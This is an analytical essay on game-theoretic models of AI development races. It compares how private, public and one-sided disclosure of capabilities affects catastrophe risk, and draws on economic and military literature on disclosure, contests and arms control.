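- **Public information:** 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e, and e/µ − e²/(3µ²) otherwise.

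The table gives the results for six races.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk rises from 0 to 33% to 42% as the teams learn more, consistent with the paper's main finding. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk rises to 56% when each team learns its own capability, then falls to 42% when they learn each other's. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this second race, even though a team still considers a rival's success half as bad as a catastrophe.

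The second race has half the enmity and half the µ of the first. The public result stays at 42% because the public formula depends only on the ratio of the two. The private result gets much worse because strong teams spend more of their advantage on safety when enmity is low, which brings all the teams' scores closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. With two teams, scores are half as spread out as capabilities when enmity (e) is 1, but only a third as spread out when e is 0.5. A team that can't see its rivals' capabilities has to guard against being overtaken by any of them, while a team that can see them only has to worry about a gap it can measure.

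### One leader and two possible rivals

The averages hide large differences between individual races. One example is the race with e = 1 and µ = 2 when a team has capability 1.5.

If a team with capability 1.5 knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = 1.5/2 = 0.75, so it runs a 25% risk of disaster if it wins. If both capabilities become public and the rival's is 1.3, the gap is 0.2, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If the rival's is 0.5, the gap is 1, so the leader chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

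The leader is equally capable in all three cases and would have won all three races. Disclosure changes its behaviour only by revealing the gap between it and its rival. This leader becomes less careful if the gap is below 0.75 and more careful if it is larger. If the rival is equally likely to be anywhere below 1.5, the two outcomes are equally likely. But a small gap can add up to 75 percentage points of risk, while a large one can remove at most 25, because the leader was already careful enough to keep the risk at 25%. On average, disclosure raises this leader's risk to 33%.

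For a weak winner, by contrast, public information does not change the average risk. A winner with a capability of 0.5 would run a 75% risk under private information, and public information can raise that to nearly 100% or lower it to 50%. All of the extra risk from publicity in this race comes from winners with a capability above 1. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 2, would take full precautions if it knew only its own capability. When capabilities are public, its average risk is 25%, because half the time it has a rival less than 1 point behind.

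### Close rivals and weak winners

The two kinds of information lead to disaster in different circumstances. Under private information, a team takes risks when it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. Under public information, even a very strong team takes risks if another team is close behind.

The first of these circumstances becomes rare much faster as µ grows. With e = 1 and µ = 10, a team with private information takes risks only if its capability is below 2, and both teams fall below 2 only 4% of the time. The teams' capabilities differ by less than 1 about 19% of the time. The risk of disaster is therefore 1.3% under private information and 9.7% under public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that, in general, the private risk eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ and the public risk only in proportion to 1/µ.

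Adding teams widens the gap between public and private risk when µ is large. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the private risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. But it raises the public risk from about 8% to 19%, because the best of five teams often has a close rival. This suggests that publishing capabilities is more dangerous when more teams are competing, if the model is right about how teams respond.

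For two teams, and for µ of at least 1 + e, the formulas also give the exact point at which public information becomes the riskier of the two:

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

Public information becomes riskier once µ exceeds about 1.67 when e = 0.5, about 2.17 when e = 0.25, and about 4.1 when e = 0.1. If e is above roughly 0.62, public information is riskier throughout the range that the condition covers. At full enmity, the two are equally risky up to µ = 1, and public information is riskier at every higher value.

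Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e)³ in place of (1 + e)². The cube doesn't follow from the 2013 formulas. At e = 1, it would put the crossover at µ = 3, but public information is already riskier at µ = 2 (a 42% risk against 33%).

### An information hazard, with exceptions

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an example of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its simplest examples are technical, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. In the race model, teams learn only about capability levels, not how to build anything, yet they can all end up worse off.

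More information can raise risk in a race because a competitor can't safely ignore a fact that its rivals also know and will act on. Someone acting alone can always ignore a fact that doesn't help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the general point that information can have negative value in strategic situations. Bostrom illustrates this with two drivers speeding towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't swerve at the right moment, so a rational opponent has to give way.

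In the body of the 2013 paper, Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private when enmity and µ are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share more in those circumstances, and to keep their knowledge to themselves when either is high. The abstract omits this exception and says that more knowledge means more danger, as does the abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice*. The 2016 abstract also questions whether the results would persist in more realistic models, but the exception already exists in the simple one.

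Later authors have mostly repeated the short version of this result. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe the model as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom, one of the model's creators, applied it to openness about capabilities in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He writes in a note that in one simple model such openness would, in expectation, make the race worse even if it revealed nothing useful for designing AI. In the main text he is more cautious and calls the effect of this openness mixed. It could help governments and others to plan, and it could lead to better forecasts of the risks and more investment in controlling AI. Bova and colleagues likewise write only that more knowledge "can" raise the overall risk.

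The exception is sizable. Between two teams at full enmity, publicity adds the most risk when µ is about 3.3, raising it by 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%. In the last row of the table, where enmity is 0.1, publicity cuts the risk by about 50 points. Someone who knew nothing about e or µ could not use this model to argue for secrecy in general.

Nobody has measured e or µ for AI development, so it is uncertain which row fits it best. Two rival states probably have a higher e than two companies in the same country, because such companies share investors and hire each other's staff. µ is high if dropping every precaution would save a developer only a few weeks while the leading developers are a year apart, and low if safety work takes up much of the schedule and the leaders are nearly level. I can't justify a more precise reading of the formulas, because the model also puts capability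 and safety on a common scale that no one has tried to construct for real developers.

### What a publication policy can change

Developers can't choose ignorance, however attractive the zeros in the table make it look. "No information" means teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the case as a lower bound on what states know.

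Developers now test their own models constantly. They may still be unsure how far those models are from the finish, but withholding a system card would not undo what they have learned from testing. A developer that stops publishing can at most move its rivals from public information towards private information, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table. Which of the two carries more risk depends on e and µ. Real disclosures also tend to reveal only one side's position, a case the model doesn't include.

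The model does help distinguish disclosure from proliferation. Bostrom argues that openness about algorithms and source code would make the race closer, because developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. In the model's terms, sharing methods shrinks Δ, which makes a leader less safe whenever the gap is public and smaller than e. Publishing test results reveals Δ to the other team without changing it.

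Reducing enmity may lower risk more than keeping information private. With µ = 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. Switching from public to private information while e stays at 1 cuts it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues propose that developers promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit, which lowers the effective enmity because the loser has less to lose.

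Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. In the race with µ = 2, the trust created by openness would have to lower enmity (e) from 1 to about 0.76 to make public information as safe as private information is at full enmity. The model can't show whether openness would do this, because it treats enmity as fixed. It also has the teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed as they go, and in their model hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

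## When public knowledge of capabilities lowers risk

The better developer can lose a race because a training run fails or a weaker team has a better idea. Armstrong and colleagues left this kind of luck out of their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online 2023) keep most of that model's rules for a race between two states but let luck partly decide the outcome. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides who wins.

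### What luck does to the race

A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. If its rival's performance is k′, the state wins with probability:

exp(mk) / (exp(mk) + exp(mk′))

Here exp() is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

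The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are exactly level. Suppose both choose safety s, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, where e is enmity, so the gain is mε/4 × es. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/2. Setting the two equal gives:

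s = min(1, 2/(me))

At full enmity, evenly matched rivals take complete precautions as long as m is no more than 2. At m = 6 they choose a safety level of one third, so the risk of disaster is 67%, and at m = 50 the risk is 96%. Without luck, disaster was certain for evenly matched rivals at full enmity.

Luck makes lopsided races somewhat more dangerous, though it makes close ones much safer. With a publicly known gap of 1, full enmity and m = 6, the stronger state chooses a safety of about 0.95 under the model's payoffs, and the weaker one chooses about 0.20. The overall risk is 19%, largely because the weaker state wins 18% of the time and takes few precautions. Without luck, the stronger state would win for certain and take full precautions.

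### Private and public information compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting corners gains a developer little when luck mostly determines who wins. They prove this for the cases of no information and private information. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit where luck plays no part than when the race is a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk falls slightly once m passes about 20. They also find that risk is never higher with no information than with private information.

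Public knowledge still has the same two opposing effects as in the 2013 model. It makes states more cautious when their capabilities are far apart, but it leads close rivals to drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the second effect weakens quickly as luck begins to matter, because a little luck changes incentives most when two states perform almost equally well. The weak states that cause much of the risk under private information respond more gradually as luck becomes more important.

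Their main figure illustrates this with enmity e = 0.9 and a maximum capability µ = 1.44. At those values, private and public information carry the same risk in a race without luck, so luck causes any difference between them at lower m. The two curves cross at about m = 6. Below that, private information is riskier, and above it public information is. Working through the paper's formulas gives approximately these risks:

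| Decisiveness m | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The private column is unreliable because the published formula calculates a state's chance of winning from the gap in capability, while the rules of the game use the gap in performance. A stronger state puts more of its advantage into safety, which narrows the performance gap and gives luck more influence than the formula accounts for. Solving the game numerically from its stated payoffs at m = 4 gives a private risk of about 24%, not 36%. This is below the public risk of 31%, so private information is safer at this point, although the figure shows public information as safer.

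This weakens the claim that a less decisive race favours openness, but it doesn't affect the 2013 model's exception for low enmity and low µ, or the finding that luck lowers risk. That finding may matter more for publication policy. If m is low, rivals gain little by cutting corners, so a developer does little harm by revealing that the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. They give the winner's safety a weight γ between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Risk rises as the loser's weight grows, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. With no information, no luck and the figure's values of e and µ, weighting both sides equally raises the expected risk from 20% to 56%. This version fits AI better than the basic one because every developer trains and deploys powerful models during the race, so the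 loser can cause an accident too.

### What both models leave out

**Repeated choices.** In both models, each competitor chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the other does. Real developers release AI models every few months and watch each other. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do the same. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. The firms can tacitly agree to keep pace with it, each prepared to race if it catches the other going faster.

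Hidden capability undermines that arrangement. If outsiders see a firm's models only after a fixed delay, the firm can secretly race during that time and build a lead before its rival can respond. If the threshold rises at half of the firms' top speed, a six-week delay, as with Mythos Preview, gives a firm that cheats a lead worth three weeks of full-speed work.

Fudenberg and Koh find that no amount of openness sustains restraint when the danger from racing is low, while restraint is possible with any lag when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint is possible only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

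This is a strong objection to applying the one-shot models to policy, because information has a use in this model that the one-shot models rule out. But openness makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so two developers that distrust each other could publish everything and still race.

Changing a model's timing can also reverse the finding that closer races are more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which competitors learn over time. In it, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and safer when enmity is low. A developer that is behind but can still catch up may gamble, while one that is level could wait. If so, an honest report that a bitter rival is six months ahead could be more dangerous than a report of a tie.

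**The trade-off between safety and performance.** Both models assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. Emery-Xu and colleagues called this assumption restrictive in their August 2023 draft, but the published version omits that comment. They cited earlier work in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave, meaning roughly that the first precautions reduce performance only a little and only the last ones reduce it a lot. Some safety techniques make models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and a developer would adopt those however close its rivals were.

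**Other responses.** Both models also hold capability fixed, so a competitor that learns it is behind can only cut its safety or accept its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are too short for a state to enlarge its budget much. The assumption fits AI companies poorly, because they can raise money and rent more chips within months. A company that learns it is behind may first spend more and leave its safety work alone. That would speed up the race without the effect that the models measure.

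The models draw each competitor's capability independently at random. But AI developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their capabilities probably move together. Close races would then be more common than in the models, which would make public information look worse. A developer could also guess its rival's position from its own, so secrecy would hide less.

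The race models here treat each competitor as a single rational player that knows how bad it would be to lose. A real developer contains people who disagree about that. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement in favour of pacing AI development that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. A report that alarms a chief executive into going faster may also help the staff who want to slow down, and none of these models can represent both reactions inside one company.

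### The jump in rewards

Another objection is that these models emphasize information, when the danger comes from winning being worth much more than coming second. Without that gap, a competitor would have no reason to cut corners, and information about a rival only helps it judge when doing so is worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues include the gap deliberately because they think a new military technology could bring a sudden, discontinuous shift in power. If the gap drives the danger, narrowing it would do more good than hiding test results.

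In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from labs competing for a commercial prize. In Gan's model, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

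In the baseline, the labs use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes the speed and the probability as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the prize is instead awarded by a lottery that doesn't depend on arrival dates, the labs take 55 months and the probability falls to 12%. A shared rule that maximises their joint payoff lowers it only a little further, to 6%.

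When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, the contest accounts for almost all of the difference between racing and the common rule. But racing labs also ignore most of the danger they impose on each other. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The average over the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%. The prize therefore matters a great deal in this model, but its effect depends partly on each lab bearing only part of the risk.

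Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the starker conclusion that the most reckless player determines how much care is possible. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. If the loosest restrictions cross an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a player an advantage. The most reckless player determines the level of care because once it loosens its restrictions, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs.

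In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. With two players and an outcome that responds moderately to their strength, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7%. If the outcome is ten times as responsive, it rises to about 42%. A small prize can therefore produce a very dangerous race if a slight advantage nearly guarantees winning.

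### What the newer models say about information

The newer models are little help in deciding whether developers should reveal their capabilities. Nobody in Polborn's model has a hidden capability, so a system card would have nothing to disclose. Polborn notes that his question differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who were mainly interested in what teams know.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In their abstract, they attribute the risk to market structure, resources and institutions, and don't mention what firms know about each other. Citing either paper as evidence for or against publishing would be a mistake.

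In the 2013 model, publicity tends to become more dangerous as more teams compete, provided that capability matters much more than skipping precautions. The newer papers disagree about whether extra competitors raise the risk. In Polborn's 2025 model, the risk is highest with two players. With five, the 7% in his example falls to about 4%, and the 42% to 32%. More rivals make a small increase in strength less likely to win the prize, but a player that causes a catastrophe still loses just as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find instead that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed and raises the risk. The case for restricting publication because more companies have joined the race therefore depends on which of these results is right.

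Gan considers the publication of research findings, which is closer to proliferation than to disclosure. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would fully share in the danger its research added. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule.

This is compatible with the argument that sharing methods makes a race closer and so more dangerous, because that argument applies to partial sharing. Rivals who share only partially end up close together and can still overtake each other. If sharing is instant and total, nobody can hold a lead, so nobody can win by cutting corners. Gan accepts that real releases are partial, because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

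### How decisive the AI race is

Nobody has measured m for AI, but Gan's model can be used to estimate it roughly. His contest has the same mathematical form as the one in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with months of lead in place of units of performance. A competitor gains one unit of performance by dropping all its precautions, so m depends on how many months that would save and how much each month improves the odds of winning.

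Gan sets the second number so that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives the lab a 71% chance of beating a single rival. He chose this value to make the labs in his model race at the assumed speed, so it isn't an estimate from data. The table shows m for his value and two higher ones.

| Effect of a one-year lead on the odds | Dropping precautions saves 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
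|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 to 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Two evenly matched rivals at full enmity begin to cut their safety once m exceeds 2. With Gan's figure, they would take full precautions even if dropping them saved two years. If a year's lead made victory 99% certain and dropping precautions saved a year, their risk of disaster would be 57%. But low decisiveness does not guarantee safety. Gan's labs face a 75% probability of catastrophe at the lowest of these three settings, partly because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. In his model, halving the effect of a lead lowers that probability to 49%, and doubling it raises it to 81%.

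Developers imitate each other quickly, which suggests that the commercial race belongs near the top of the table. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American leaders, and their developers publish many of their methods. On Anthropic's capability index, its best released model was only three points ahead of OpenAI's, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. A small gap does not by itself show that the race has low decisiveness, because a narrow lead could still bring a lasting advantage. But if followers can offer something similar within months and customers can switch to it, the leader's advantage is temporary.

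The best evidence on the other side is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, by a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic if METR's November estimates are right. That speed-up was the main reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts.

A lead could then grow by itself. If AI made a developer's research 1.7 times as fast as that of a rival with no such help, the developer would gain more than eight months on the rival in a year. This is an extreme case, because rivals also use AI in their research. But developers can restrict the help others get from their models, as Anthropic did with Claude in June 2026.

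Predictable progress may also make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one in ways that developers understand. Language models have moved some way from the first case towards the second. Their 2023 article used language models as an example of hype, cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and warned that exaggerated hopes of rapid progress could make a race more dangerous. Experts' forecasts have since moved much closer, so a developer now has better reasons to think that a small lead will matter.

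Competitors' beliefs about m, how decisive the race is, affect their behaviour as much as its true value does. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut back on safety because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it does not think so itself. Some American officials talk as though speed decides the race. A Lawfare article quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. A RAND race model, which weighs the advantage of moving first against shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI, also suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

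On this evidence, decisiveness is probably low to moderate for selling AI models and higher for automating AI research, and it seems to have risen during 2026. This alone doesn't justify secrecy, because if leads start to compound, the gaps between developers will also widen, and in the one-shot models a wide, publicly known gap makes the leader more careful. Disclosure looks most dangerous shortly before leads start to compound, when developers are still nearly level and each expects a small lead to become permanent soon.

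## Models in which developers choose what to reveal

A developer that publishes a system card shows its position to every rival without learning theirs. The one-shot race models don't cover this case, because in them either everyone knows every capability or nobody knows a rival's, and no competitor chooses what to reveal. Economists and political scientists have studied that choice, mostly for firms and armies.

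### When only one side publishes

A small extension of the 2013 model keeps full enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability µ of 2. A publisher with capability 1.5 issues a card describing both its model and its safeguards, so the rival knows the publisher's score (capability minus safety) before choosing its own safety. The publisher still knows nothing about the rival.

At full enmity, the rival gets nothing if it loses, so it gives up just enough safety to overtake the publisher whenever it can. A publisher with safety s therefore wins only if the rival's capability is below 1.5 − s. The publisher's expected payoff is s(1.5 − s)/2, which is highest at s = 0.75.

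The publisher would have chosen the same safety level, 0.75, if nobody had published. Its score is also 0.75, and any rival with a capability above that can beat it. For example, a rival with a capability of 1.3 wins by setting its safety just below 0.55, at a 45% risk of disaster. The more capable team always wins in the 2013 equilibria for private and public information, but it can lose here. Publishing alone cuts the publisher's chance of winning from 75% to 37.5% and its expected payoff from 0.56 to 0.28. The payoff would have been 0.50 if the rival had published too, so a strong developer has good reason to prefer mutual disclosure to publishing alone.

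The overall risk of disaster depends on who does the publishing:

| Publisher's capability | Neither publishes | Only the publisher does | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 34% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| Average over all capabilities | 33% | 33% | 42% |

When a weak developer publishes, strong rivals learn that they can take full precautions and still win, but weaker rivals learn exactly how much caution they must drop when a strong developer publishes. The American leaders write the most about dangerous capabilities, so the row for 1.5 is probably more relevant. The three figures in that row fall to 0%, 6% and 25% when enmity (e) is 0.5.

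The example depends on the publisher keeping the safeguards it described. If the publisher could quietly weaken them afterwards, it would undercut any rival that had narrowly beaten it, and neither side would have a predictable best choice.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) bears on whether a rival would publish in return. It studies several parties trying to influence the same audience. Under some conditions, each reveals more when the others do, provided that concealing or falsifying information is costly. If disclosure is costly instead, openness by one party can lead another to reveal less. This suggests a use for laws that penalise false or missing safety reports, since they make concealment costly.

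### Why silence does not always give a developer away

A classic argument implies that developers have little choice about publishing. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score, developers can prove their scores at no cost, and all of them want to look safe. If everyone stays silent, readers assume each model has the average score, so the developer with the best score gains by publishing. That lowers the average among those still silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

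In practice many people stay silent anyway. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) gives the examples of defendants who decline to testify and politicians who keep their tax returns private.

One reason some developers stay silent is that publishing can harm them. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing harms a developer as much as losing 0.1 points. A developer with score v then compares v − 0.1 with the average score of developers that stay silent. The two are equal at v = 0.2, so the bottom fifth stay silent. For an AI developer, the harm comes mostly from what rivals might learn. Anthropic, for example, cut the evidence behind METR's estimate of its research speed.

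Readers can also infer less from a developer's silence when it may have no result to publish. If readers think that only half of developers have run the test, those that scored below about 0.41 can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that haven't run it. If readers think 90% have run it, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. A government could therefore make silence more informative by requiring developers to run the test, even without requiring them to publish the result.

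The assumption that everyone agrees on which news is good fits AI worst of these models' assumptions. Customers like a powerful model, but a regulator may prefer a harmless one. A developer may not even know how it wants to look to rivals. A leader might want to look so strong that a laggard gives up, or so ordinary that the laggard doesn't ask its investors for more money. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes research in which silence can be the best policy for someone unsure what the audience prefers.

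In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev models actors who want to look weak. His example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but American commanders thought at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. An open deployment might have deterred the American advance, but it would have exposed the Chinese troops to air attack and given the Americans time to prepare.

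In the model, a state makes a demand, and its opponent can accept it or fight, with or without arming further. Suppose arming costs a tenth of the prize and cuts a strong state's chance of victory by 20 percentage points but a weak one's by only 5, so that it is worthwhile only against a strong state. The opponent then arms if it thinks the probability that the state is strong is above (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05), or one third. A strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one to keep the opponent's estimate below one third. It gets worse terms if the opponent accepts, but if they fight, the opponent has not armed further.

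A leading developer's rival could have a similar threshold for buying more chips. If so, a modest system card, or none, would be poor evidence that the leading developer had little to report.

Those who keep their capabilities secret may still have easy ways to prove them. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have found many easy and credible ways to reveal their strength. In 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to improve his position in a negotiation. Lindsey argues that states don't do this more often because an uninformed opponent fights less effectively, which gives both strong and weak states a reason to hide what they have.

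### How news of progress changes a rival's effort

A developer that reads about a competitor's breakthrough learns that the result is achievable and that the competitor achieved it first. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) separate the effects of these two facts in a model of a research contest. News of progress encourages participants who doubted that the goal was achievable, but discourages those who now see a smaller chance of winning. They call this discouragement the competition effect.

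Their contest has two stages. Nobody knows whether the first is feasible, but anyone who completes it can finish the second with enough effort. Once one participant is through the first stage, the laggard continues only if the prize is large enough. If future rewards count as much as present ones, the condition is:

prize ≥ (expected cost of the second stage) × (1 + 2 × T₁/T₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the average durations of the two stages. If the first stage takes a tenth as long as the second, the prize must be at least 1.2 times the cost of the second stage. If the stages take equally long, the prize must be at least three times that cost. A laggard therefore stays in the race when catching up takes little time compared with the remaining work. AI developers often imitate each other within months, so a well-funded developer will seldom quit on learning that a rival is ahead, unless the remaining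 work is short.

Under full disclosure, participants also learn from a rival's lack of progress. Suppose two participants each start with a 50% belief that the first stage is feasible, and each would have completed it by now with probability 50% if it were. A participant who sees only their own failure should lower that belief to 33%, and one who also knows that the rival has failed should lower it to 20%. Full disclosure therefore makes participants give up sooner when neither makes progress. Bimpikis and colleagues find that, with the same prize budget, someone is more likely to reach the goal when the organiser hides partial progress. When the goal is reached, however, it is reached faster under full disclosure, provided the final prize keeps the laggard competing.

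The best design is often a silent period, in which the organiser announces nothing until a set date and then reveals any progress. This always does better than immediate disclosure when the final prize is large enough to keep the laggard competing. It also does better than complete secrecy if the second stage is very long and participants start out doubtful enough.

But the contest's organiser wants as much useful effort as possible, and nobody in the model can cause a disaster. A government worried about an AI race may want less effort, at least on capability, so it can't adopt these recommendations unchanged. The silent period that keeps contestants working might also keep AI companies racing towards something that none of them had found feasible. Bimpikis and colleagues also assume that announcements go to everyone, so their model doesn't cover the one-sided case.

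News of a developer's progress encourages rivals only if they were unsure such progress was possible. Few AI developers still doubt that larger or better-trained models will perform better, so a general claim of progress should encourage them less than it once did. Specific news can still encourage them, and Anthropic's low figure for training compute may have encouraged companies with fewer chips.

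Contest theory doesn't settle how hard the two sides work after they learn the gap between them, either. Bimpikis and colleagues cite one earlier model in which the leader works harder as the gap shrinks, and another in which firms work hardest when far ahead or far behind. In *Fighting for Lemons*, rivals are unsure how much the prize is worth, and losing a round suggests to the loser that the winner has reason to value it highly. This encourages the loser, so total effort is higher when information is private than when it is public. Rivals can draw a similar inference from a safety paper, since a developer that takes expensive precautions over a technology evidently expects a lot from it.

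### Patent or conceal

A firm with a new method can choose between publishing it for a reward and keeping it secret. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. If the rival's discoveries are public, a firm may follow a "fall-back" strategy, in which it looks for the faster technology until its rival finds it, then rushes to finish with the old one.

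Suppose the old technology takes 12 months on average to produce the product and the new one takes six. If finding the new technology takes less than three months, both firms keep looking whatever the rival has found. If it takes between four and six months, neither ever looks. News of a rival's discovery changes what a firm does only if finding the technology takes between three and four months, so a firm need not react to everything it reads. These thresholds follow from the paper's formulas when no firm can patent the technology.

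A firm that patents a discovery can sell its rival a licence. But the rival also learns from the patent that it should change its plans, which strengthens its position in the negotiation. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when winning is worth a great deal and the law strongly protects someone who was already using the method in secret. When less is at stake, firms patent and license.

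A safety paper informs rivals, as a patent does, but it usually brings no licence fees to compensate. If the comparison with patents holds, developers will publish less as they come to think the prize is enormous. But a patent both spreads a method and reveals that the firm has it, so the model doesn't predict how developers would treat a test result that contains no method.

### Transparency that exposes a state to attack

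States have a further reason for secrecy, because a rival that knows their strength can use the knowledge against them. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that begin with no secrets from each other, invest in their militaries, and then bargain. In the model, each state wants to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though the uncertainty can lead to war.

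Meirowitz and Ramsay give a small example of how this happens in *Investing in Failure*. A mediator offers two states half each of a disputed prize worth 1. A state that has secretly armed rejects the offer, because it does better by fighting an unarmed neighbour. Arming is worth the expense if the other state is sure not to arm, but not if it is sure to. Each state therefore arms at random, which creates uncertainty without any outside source. Suppose an armed state gets 0.7 from fighting an unarmed one, which gets 0.1, two armed states get 0.15 each, and arms cost 0.15. Each state then arms a third of the time, and war follows in 56% of cases.

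In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro reports a result from work with Alexandre Debs that peace always prevails if rivals can see a state's military investments perfectly, because a state won't begin a dangerous build-up when it knows its rivals would strike to stop it.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to be open because inspections have to satisfy two conditions at once. They must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but any inspections that would catch more than 40% of cheating also expose a state's defences, no agreement can work. Coe and Vaynman show that without the second condition, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

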